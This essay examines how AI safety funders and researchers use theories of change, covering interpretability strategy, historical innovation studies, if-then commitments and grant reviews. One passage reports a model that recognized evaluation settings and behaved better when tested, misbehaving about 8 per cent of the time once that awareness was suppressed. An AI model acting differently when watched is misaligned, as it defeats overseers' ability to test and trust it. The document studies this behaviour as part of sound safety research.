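AI models did worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human label 60 per cent of the time. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. Still, by August 2026 general progress in AI had not produced a clear improvement on this task.

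The models overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points. A model that screens applications for a funder might likewise overrate those that repeat the wording of the funder's call, which would be a particular problem if the call supplies its own theory of change.

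### What changes a funder's decision

The funders' published criteria show what they intend to consider, but not how much a theory of change affects who gets funded. ARM Fund puts theory of change first in its list of criteria, but its managers give each proposal a single score, so outsiders can't tell how much the theory contributes. The Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 applicants who had worked on their theories with a sponsor. Those 101 had already been chosen over about 700 others, and they might have done just as well with their first drafts.

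There is better evidence for some influences that no funder lists as a criterion. One grantmaker saw promising proposals fail for lack of staff time, and Coefficient Giving admits that what its evaluators happened to know shaped its research areas. One critic counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams, and suggested that this helps explain why so much money goes to research. That is plausible, but the same funders might prefer research for other reasons. The results from *TASTE* suggest that the choice of reviewer also matters, because two researchers who read the same proposals quickly may rank them quite differently.

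The Alignment Project could test whether its revisions change funding decisions with little extra work. The panel could score each shortlisted proposal before the sponsor starts work, and a second panel could score the revised version. If both panels chose nearly the same 60 proposals, the revisions would have had little effect on who got funded, although they might still have improved the research. If the choices differed, a third panel would have to score some of the original versions to show how much of the difference came from changing the reviewers.

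ARM Fund could ask its managers to score a proposal before they read the investigator's assessment, and again afterwards. Without separate first scores, a funder can't tell whether five people each found a theory of change convincing or four of them followed the first. The people behind grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money, considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another in their first grant round but decided against it.

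How applicants phrase the first few hundred words probably matters more than the quality of the full map. They may have to write those words several times. *We're building grantmaking.ai* reports that people who need money fill in slightly different forms with the same questions for as many as five funders. The nonprofit can keep one short statement of its end result, adopter, assumptions and dates, and adapt it to each form. For Coefficient Giving's call, it would add which of the two scenarios the audit addresses, and for ARM Fund, how the audit might do harm. It should keep the 1.5 per cent estimate the same in every version, because the grantmakers at different funders talk to each other.

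## Whether exploratory research needs a theory of change in advance

Funders assume in their forms that applicants can explain in advance how somebody will use their results. The nonprofit can do this because it designed its audit for a purpose. A researcher who wants to know how language models store facts may have no adopter in mind. People in the field disagree about whether that is a fault in the project or normal for exploratory research.

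The disagreement became public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published two posts about how it now chooses its work.

### What the DeepMind team stopped doing

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why a Google DeepMind team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler parts that should ideally each match one concept. It scored them on how accurately a few of these parts could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but a perfect reconstruction was probably out of reach, and the team didn't know how good an imperfect one had to be before it was useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024.

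The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a detector built from such parts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. They were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as models' internal record of which people and places they have facts about. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better. The team made autoencoders a lower priority, a decision it thinks it could not have made confidently from the reconstruction scores.

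The other result that persuaded the team came from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it had become much better at recognizing tests. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, and took the difference, v. They then subtracted v from the model's activity, h, while it ran:

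h′ = h − αv

where α sets how strongly they push. With its awareness of the test partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best version of v came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite all the effort that had gone into them. The vector could in principle have contained some misalignment of its own, and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this but considers it important to check.

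### Focused and exploratory projects

The team now distinguishes two kinds of project. A focused project starts from a theory of change. Researchers pick a problem they would need to solve along the way as their "North Star", then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the North Star. For example, if they want to judge whether future models are aligned, the North Star might be to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

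One focused project that the team supervised addressed training data with a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Its proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained such a cue, and to keep the model from learning it while leaving the data unchanged. The researchers discarded several methods and switched datasets before something worked, but they kept the same theory of change.

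An exploratory project starts from a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several points of view. Examples are real cases of deception, or models that write out their reasoning before answering. In its companion post, Google DeepMind still wants at least one somewhat plausible story about how the work could help. The researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and ask themselves every few days what the big idea is. Then they look for a proxy task to test what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on, or extend the period once.

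In one such project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the original model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as when the reasoning model writes "Wait" and backtracks. The original model also backtracked fairly well when the researchers inserted "Wait" themselves, so they thought training might have mostly taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of this test last, and they never needed to know who would use the result.

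The team's rules for exploratory work require a good deal less than most funders do. Researchers don't have to say who will adopt their results, how, or when the results will make anyone safer.

### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Richard Ngo objected even to this in a comment under the first post. He is an independent researcher who previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Richard Ngo*. He expects that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He wrote of the most important breakthroughs that it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance". Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, or Darwin how evolution would, especially before they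 had worked out their theories.

The team had anticipated this objection in its post. It concedes that strict time limits may sacrifice some breakthroughs and wants part of the field to do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. But most people in interpretability already prefer curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the team thinks the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good with a pragmatic one. Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with having been right about many of these points first, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo answered that such work can reduce risk, but only with luck, which he would rather not rely on.

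In his talk, Nanda wants findings to be true, which an objective test can show, and also useful, which is why the test has to track a North Star. Newton and Darwin would have had trouble only with usefulness. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid with a nectar tube nearly a foot long and predicted that there was a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists described one in 1903. Ngo's examples are therefore good evidence against requiring exploratory researchers to name a use, but not against requiring them to look for a test. They do suggest that some tests take much longer than two weeks.

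They are also examples of curiosity that led to useful results. Newton also spent decades on alchemy out of curiosity, and nothing came of it. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that alignment researchers now worry about. A theory of change at least prompts researchers to ask who else might use their results.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) used the example of Galileo, who showed Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope and then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised his account. Galileo would have done rather well under the DeepMind team's rules. He had a new instrument, a setting that hardly anyone had explored and an open question about whether the Earth orbits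 the Sun, and he found Jupiter's moons about seven months after first hearing of the telescope.

The DeepMind team's favourite example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, is also the hardest case for its position. That work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was talking to real users. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Another project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found anything. The team's explanation is that Lindsey's group has early access to new models and unusually good judgment about what to pursue, and that most researchers can't count on either. That is plausible, but it means the time limit is a safeguard for researchers without those advantages rather than a description of how discoveries happen.

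Researchers who want complete understanding can also set themselves tests. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, describes some in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. If a few components of a model explain a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when researchers disable everything else. In 2022 the best explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret. Such a test shows whether an explanation is true, but Gao's argument that it will be useful is more general. He thinks advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a method works can better predict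 when it will stop working.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models when they write something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a careless test and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. In 2026 a critic who otherwise supported the pragmatic approach objected that this advice doesn't explain how to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal, and that researchers could waste months before they found out.

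Some of the drift is predictable. Suppose a method's score on a proxy task is the sum of how well it would work on the real problem and how well it suits the task's quirks, and that these two parts are independent and vary equally between methods. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over a typical method comes from the quirks. A method that scores 20 points above average on the proxy task would be about 10 points better than average on the real problem.

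The nonprofit could measure this by keeping a second proxy task that nobody uses during development. If the audit leads by 20 points on AuditBench and by 10 on the second task, the team learns roughly how much of its progress was real. But the comparison only reveals reliance on quirks that the two tasks don't share. If both use planted objectives, the audit could do equally well on both and still fail when used at a developer.

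Yogesh has nearly the opposite worry in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Work on a model's internal activity is expensive. If funders and managers judge it against cheap methods that ignore the internals, the projects that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not they explained anything. That fairly describes how sparse autoencoders lost priority, though the DeepMind team would reply that the earlier scores hadn't explained much either.

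### What Hindsight and TRACES counted

The US government tried to settle a similar argument with data in the 1960s. Two groups of researchers traced innovations back to the work that made them possible and reached opposite conclusions.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation, which funds basic research |
| What the researchers traced | 20 weapons systems and other major military equipment | Five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and magnetic ferrites, a material in early computer memories |
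| How far back they looked | About 20 years | As far as the trail led; for ferrites, to chemistry from 1895 |
| What they found | 91 per cent of key events were technology and 9 per cent science, including 0.3 per cent undirected science | 70 per cent of key events were research with no practical mission, 20 per cent were research with one, and 10 per cent were development |

The time windows explain much of the difference. In TRACES, research without a mission was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a study that stopped at 20 years would have missed much of it. Hindsight also counted only the advances that a new weapon used and its predecessor did not. Sherwin and Isenson report in *Project Hindsight* that only 10 per cent of these advances existed when the earlier system was designed. But missiles from 1950 and 1965 both depend on Newton's mechanics, so the count could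 not have included his work.

The two groups also classified events differently. Hindsight's researchers could count a new material as technology, while those behind TRACES might have called it research without a mission. Each sponsor also had a stake in the answer. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight in advance. This is a reason to be careful with the 70 per cent, but a 20-year window is still too short.

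A funder can't use either study to decide what to support, because both started from successes, as an outcome harvest does. Suppose 900 undirected projects led to 70 key events and 100 directed projects led to 20. The undirected projects would account for most of the events, as in TRACES, but only about 8 per cent of them would have produced one, compared with 20 per cent of the directed projects.

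Alignment researchers could use the steering of Sonnet 4.5 to argue for either answer. In the last year of its history, researchers were doing directed work to fix a test that had stopped working. But the history going back to 2013 also includes a discovery that had nothing to do with testing models for misalignment, which was that arithmetic on word representations gives sensible results. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen".

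The lags matter more for alignment than the percentages do. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Research that isn't used for 20 to 30 years would come too late. A commenter on Gao's post suggests counting a line of research as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort "plus maybe lots of AI labour". If AI agents greatly speed up research, the historical lags are a weaker guide to which projects will finish in time, but nobody knows how much the lags will shrink.

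### Research that starts from a need

Both studies assumed that innovation follows research. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that models showing innovation as a smooth, linear process badly misrepresent its causes. *Chain-linked model* summarizes their alternative, in which innovation starts with an unmet need in the market. People design something, redesign it, produce it and sell it, and problems at any stage send them back to an earlier one. They draw on existing knowledge throughout and commission new research when that knowledge has a gap.

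Science can also follow invention. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on their efficiency in 1824. His work became a foundation of thermodynamics.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 fits this model quite well. Anthropic needed a working test, and its researchers tried an existing method, which was good enough. If it had failed, they would have had a well-defined question for basic research. On this account, exploratory researchers can use a theory of change to find gaps in knowledge without having to predict what will fill them.

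The linear model still has defenders. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts some of the criticisms but attributes many others to loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions. And a model that starts with a need does not easily account for work like Darwin's, which met no need that anyone could have named.

### Britain's two-page impact statements

From 2009, Britain's research councils, which became part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) in 2018, required nearly all grant applicants to submit a "Pathways to Impact" statement. In up to two pages, applicants had to explain who might benefit from the research and what they would do to help that happen. The government wanted to show that public spending on research produced economic and social benefits, and the councils hoped that researchers would start thinking about users earlier. The councils insisted that they weren't asking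 anyone to predict impact, which was, at least in principle, a reasonable answer to objections like Ngo's.

In practice, many applicants made predictions anyway. For a study published in 2017, Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed academics in Britain and Australia. Many admitted that they or their colleagues exaggerated the likely impact of their work, or more or less made it up, because they thought they had to do so to win funding. Interviews can't show how common this was across all applications. Such predictions are what Gasper called a logic-less frame, a justification that people write after they have decided what to do.

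UKRI dropped the separate statement in March 2020. It presented the change as a way to reduce paperwork, and said that impact had become a normal part of planning research. The decision suggests that UKRI no longer thought two extra pages were worthwhile. Applicants still had to consider impact in the main part of the proposal, so the decision was not a judgment that researchers can't foresee the uses of their work.

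The DeepMind team's rules avoid the worst of this problem because researchers have to show evidence after exploring instead of promising a benefit beforehand. It is easier to invent a plausible beneficiary than a result that survives a test. The team can enforce these rules because it supervises its own projects. To do the same, a funder that pays for two years at a time would have to check on grantees much more often than most funders do.

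### A theory for the whole portfolio

A funder could instead supply the theory of change, as Coefficient Giving did in its call for proposals, and have it cover a whole set of exploratory grants. Several people in the interpretability debate ended up near this position. One sceptic of Gao's goal still wanted most of the research behind it in the overall portfolio, because it seemed especially likely to produce new tools. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both sides, argues that each is right about something important but also misses something.

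OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives reasons of this kind for the company's contribution to the Alignment Project. AI companies have an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but not in many conceptual and theoretical questions, and ideas that don't fit a company's plans need to be pursued elsewhere. OpenAI also wants to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as models improve. It helps if outside researchers make different assumptions from the company's, because they are then unlikely to fail for the same reason. The fund covers subjects as different as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

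None of these reasons depends on any one project having a route to impact. Yet the Alignment Project requires every applicant to pass its "actionable" criterion, and OpenAI states that its money doesn't influence the selection process. A mathematician whose work is valuable to the fund mainly because it is unlike everything else may still have to describe a pathway to adoption and, like the British applicants, is tempted to invent one.

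A theory about a portfolio is also harder to refute than one about a project, unless the portfolio is large. Suppose a funder expects each exploratory grant to have an independent 5 per cent chance of producing something that other researchers build on. Even if the funder is right, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of 20 grants fail (0.95²⁰), so a complete failure would prove little. With 60 grants, as in the Alignment Project's first round, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, and a complete failure would be good evidence that the funder had been too optimistic.

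A fund of that size could let exploratory applicants replace the pathway to adoption with the setting they want to study, why it might matter, and a date by which they will propose a test of what they have found. It would need to cap the share of money available this way, or applicants would call their work exploratory to avoid describing a pathway. It should also record which exploratory grants led nowhere, information that neither Hindsight nor TRACES could provide.

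## Checking a map against what happened

A funder that records its failures still has to judge how much its successful grants contributed. People who know how a project turned out can nearly always tell a story in which their own work led to that outcome. Evaluators can check such stories with contribution analysis, which tests whether a programme helped cause a result, and process tracing, which shows how much a particular piece of evidence should count.

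### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis around 2000 for results that have several causes, where evaluators have no comparison group. In a 2008 brief for ILAC he described six steps. Suppose a developer holds back a model in October 2028 and retrains it, ten months after its testing team began using the nonprofit's audit. The nonprofit would proceed like this:

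1. State the causal question. Here it is whether the audit helped bring about the retraining.
2. Set out the theory of change, the risks to it and the rival explanations. The five-link map covers the theory. As for rivals, the developer's own tests may have found the objective first, or a shortage of chips may have delayed the launch anyway.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link, such as test logs and emails.
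4. Write the contribution story and look for its weak points. The nonprofit may have good evidence that the testing team ran the audit and almost none about why the executives agreed to wait.
5. Collect more evidence at those points, for instance by interviewing somebody who attended the release meeting.
6. Revise the story. If it is still weak, go back to step 4.

Mayne accepted a claim of contribution if the theory was plausible, staff had carried out the planned activities, and evidence confirmed the links. The evaluator also had to rule out the other main influences or acknowledge their contribution. Weiss had conceded that following a programme link by link can't exclude every rival explanation, but Mayne's method at least requires the evaluator to name the rivals and look for evidence of them.

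The last two steps provide much of the protection, because a team that wanted to flatter itself would stop at step 4 with a good draft. But the team chooses which rival explanations to consider, and may choose ones that are easy to rule out. The nonprofit could ask a sceptic, perhaps a group with a competing test, to write them instead.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, such as the start of a war. For each piece of evidence, they ask how likely they would be to find it if a proposed explanation were true, and how likely if it were false.

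In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that must be present if the story is true. If the evidence is missing, the story is false, but finding it means only that the story could still be true. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the story were false. Finding it nearly proves the story, while failing to find it weakens the story only slightly. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described the tests under these names in 1997.

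Both follow from the usual rule for revising a probability:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the story is true ÷ chance of it if the story is false)

Suppose the nonprofit starts out 50 per cent sure that its audit led to the retraining. The other figures are illustrative too.

| Evidence | Chance if the story is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
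|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testing team ran the audit before the decision (hoop) | 100% | 60% | 63% | 0% |
| A dated memo gives the audit as the reason for the delay (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| The testing team thanks the nonprofit warmly | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |

Flattering stories tend to rely on evidence like the thank-you, which feels like confirmation but is nearly as likely if the story is false. Before looking at the evidence, the team should write down how likely it would be if the story were true and how likely if it were false, because afterwards whatever the team has found will seem to fit only its own story.

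### The plan for if-then commitments

If-then commitments are the one large plan in alignment research that is old enough to check. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says that in early 2023 METR, where he was policy director, first formulated its request for companies to make these commitments, with help from advisers. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would have to reliably refuse to do so, and the company would have to protect it from theft. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023.

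The idea appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Those who thought the danger was remote could sign because they expected the promise to cost them nothing. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that he hoped for wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions, which would make regulation easier. Put together, these statements give a chain like this:

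```
Evaluators build tests for dangerous capabilities
    |
    |  (1) the tests show when a model reaches a threshold
    v
A developer knows that its model has become dangerous
    |
    |  (2) the developer keeps its promise
    v
It adds safeguards, or stops until they are ready
    |
    |  (3) other developers and governments
    |      see the danger and follow
    v
The law requires the same of every developer
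    |
    |  (4) the safeguards work
    v
END RESULT: protection keeps up with capability
```

METR's 2023 post already recognized that the chain could fail if cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if the risks from its competitors were unacceptably high, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

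The first link soon looked weak as well. By February 2025, Painter was warning that it was getting harder to show that a model lacked a dangerous capability. METR had spent months building research tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as experts in their first two hours.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and assessed the original theory of change, reporting that some parts had worked and others had not (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines this assessment with other evidence.

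| Assumption in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tests will give a clear answer | Mostly false. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later it still couldn't show that the risk was high |
| Developers will keep the promise when it is expensive | Untested. Anthropic added the required safeguards once, at reasonable cost, and dropped the promise before the expensive levels |
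| Other developers will adopt similar policies | True on paper. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
| A crossed threshold will persuade governments to act | False so far |
| Safeguards will be available in time | True for blocking help with biological weapons. False for stopping theft by the most capable states, which RAND considers impossible at present |

The company supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question about biological weapons, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

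The chain also has no arrow showing that the harder a promise is to keep, the more reason a developer has to misread its own tests. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models were below the next thresholds, because crossing one could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. A causal loop diagram might have revealed this incentive in 2023.

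### The dispute over what failed

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a much harsher verdict in the site's discussion of Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In his account, people worried about AI had to choose around 2023 between asking governments to slow AI down directly and asking companies for conditional promises. He estimated that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had moved to the promises and to organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would supply the tests. He considers the effort a huge waste because, he says, no company or country really signed on and the few that came close regretted it. One participant wrote that Habryka's view of RSPs had held up better than their own.

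Karnofsky replied that political will had fallen short for every plan to slow AI down, and that this counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause. He also argued that evaluations work predated the if-then idea, attracted more resources throughout, and had other uses. METR's founder said METR's theory of change had always been broader, as its aim of keeping the world informed about AI risk suggests.

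Each of them has a stake in the answer. Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy he was defending, Habryka had argued for the other plan in 2023, and METR's founder was defending METR. So documents written before the dispute are better evidence than anyone's later account of what they had meant.

### Testing the claims

Habryka's claim that nobody signed on is wrong if it means that no company adopted such a policy. GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. Painter also notes that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, up to 20 companies signed commitments to write one. Habryka has a better case if signing on means accepting a rule that a company can't easily drop, because Anthropic changed its policy.

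The promise was already changing before the rewrite. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called the change minor and said the dangers in question didn't require such protection. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell a justified change from one made so that the company could meet its own standard.

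Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. The escape clause in METR's 2023 post supports him, because nobody whose plan depended on one company stopping alone would have included it. But Anthropic's promise went further. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the earlier policy committed the company to keeping its models' risks acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. So the plan's designers didn't need a unilateral pause, but other people made decisions believing that Anthropic had promised one.

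*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the new version as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still has some if-then commitments, in an appendix, that depend on competitors. In the July 2026 text, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures.

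These promises still depend on the first link, which is whether a model counts as highly capable. It does if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI research by AI systems seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to apply. The company must now judge its competitors too, and expects to often lack the information it needs.

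Painter's 2025 talk modestly supports METR's claim to a broader theory. He described triggering security requirements as one of the things evaluations are for, as one would expect if METR also had other purposes in mind. He gave the talk a year before the dispute, so he wasn't adjusting his account to fit it. But he also said that his policy team had spent about two years on this question and planned to make the thresholds more rigorous in 2025, so if-then commitments were a large part of METR's policy work, whatever else its researchers were doing.

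Nobody has counted how much talent the plan absorbed. Habryka first thought that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic, mostly on work organized around the RSP. He later lowered his estimate of the RSP's share of Anthropic's safety work to between 15 and 20 per cent. If his estimate of 60 per cent for the rest of the field is right, the share for the whole field is about 40 per cent, which is large but not a majority.

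The participants also disagreed about whom to count. METR's founder said that only two or three of its current staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A commenter replied by pointing to 14 people at METR who had been around the field for years, many of them in policy, grantmaking or study. The founder's count leaves out people who would otherwise have lobbied governments, and they matter a lot to Habryka's argument.

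### Did the commitments lead to laws?

Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary policies would become the basis for regulation. Anthropic says its policy helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. SB 53 passes the hoop test, because it came two years after the first RSP and has a similar form. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and the safeguards they apply. The law's findings are close to a smoking gun, because California's legislators wrote there that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, which they would have been unlikely to write if the voluntary policies had played no part.

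But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and doesn't order anyone to pause. It also didn't come about as the chain predicted. Legislators made compulsory a practice that companies already had, rather than reacting to an alarming test result. Karnofsky concludes that in the present political climate it is much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet.

The federal government has done less. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. One participant in the LessWrong discussion who had defended the original RSP now thinks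 people should put less weight on its theory of change, because that theory depended heavily on regulation.

None of this shows that the alternative would have done better. Habryka's best example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Habryka considers the bill the closest anyone came to success and says it didn't depend on evaluations, although it would have required developers to test their models. Karnofsky can point to laws that passed, but they don't slow any developers down. To compare the two plans fairly, someone would have to estimate what the same people could have achieved by lobbying from 2023 on, and neither side has tried.

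The latest evidence is Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026. Eadicicco describes it as a pause in general release, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The difference matters because a trained model can do damage through internal use even if it isn't released.

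The delay is only weak evidence that capability tests can make a developer slow down. It fits the 2023 plan in that a developer slowed down alone to improve its safeguards. But Amodei called the decision proactive, not a response to an incident, and Nolan mentions no threshold that the model had crossed. Outside pressure could also explain the delay. Safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, and a coalition had declared it unsafe.

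Amodei now wants a law that would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. This is another if-then rule, but its condition is much easier to check, because a regulator would need to know only that a model is much more powerful than the last one, not that it is dangerous.

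### What Manifund counted as success

The if-then plan had a stated result to check. When Manifund reviewed in 2026 the AI safety grants it had made since 2023, it instead treated later fundraising as the main sign of success. Its favourite example is Timaeus, which received its first funding, $143,000, through Manifund in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its AI safety grants in that period.

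This treats a donation like shares in a company. Shares are worth what somebody will pay for them, but the $160 million in donations is money that Resolution has yet to spend, so it belongs under inputs on a logic model. Manifund has measured one link, from an early grant to a later funder's decision. It has not measured whether Timaeus would have found its first money elsewhere, whether anybody uses its research, or whether any AI model is safer.

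Coefficient Giving would presumably have spent the $160 million on something else. If Resolution does 5 per cent more good with it than the alternative would have, the real gain is 5 per cent of Manifund's $7.6 million, or $380,000, which is still 2.7 times the original grant. If Resolution does 5 per cent less good, the same calculation gives a loss of $380,000.

Manifund's other examples include some evidence about later links:

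| Grant | Amount | Evidence in the review | Furthest link reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | A merger and a very large grant | Later funding |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Growth from eight staff to about 40; tests of models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release | Adoption by developers |
| Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia | $27,500 | Interpretability tools used at Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Use by researchers |
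| A benchmark for hazardous knowledge | $190,000 | Standard use in research on making models forget | Use by researchers |

By this measure, we learn more about safety from the Apollo Research grant than from the one to Timaeus. Manifund is less excited about the Apollo grant because other funders had already given about $2 million, which is a fair reason to claim less credit for it.

The review's best evidence of what a grant changed comes from a much smaller grant. In October 2023 a grantmaker paid $7,200 for Rob Long to spend five weeks studying whether AI systems might be conscious. The grantmaker identified what Long would otherwise have been doing, which was applying for jobs. He later founded an organization that carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4. Manifund could look for the same kind of evidence about Timaeus. An email from mid-2023 in which its founders planned to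 take other jobs unless the money came through would be nearly conclusive evidence that the funding changed what they did.

Manifund chose its examples from the top of a ranking of its grants, reasoning that a few great successes can justify a whole programme. That is reasonable if somebody has measured the successes in the right units. Manifund also links to a list of every grant it has made, so an outsider could check how many of the others achieved nothing.

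### A routine for revising the map

The nonprofit will find all this much easier if it keeps records from the start. It needs a dated copy of every version of its map, with a probability for each link. Each time something happens, it adds a line and leaves the old ones alone. The entries up to March 2028 might look like this:

| Date | What happened | Change to the map | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
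| January 2027 | The project starts | First version | 1.5% |
| June 2027 | No developer has signed an access agreement | The team switches to open models and lowers "carries over to frontier models" from 0.4 to 0.25 | 0.9% |
| December 2027 | The audit works on the AuditBench models | The first link has held | 1.9% |
| March 2028 | No testing team has run the audit on an unreleased model | The project ends | |

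Five links are too few to show whether the team forecasts well, so it should also make smaller predictions, such as whether a tester will reply within a month. Suppose it makes 12 independent predictions and gives each a 30 per cent chance. If those estimates are right, the chance that none comes true is only about 1.4 per cent (0.7¹²), so if none does, the team was almost certainly too optimistic.

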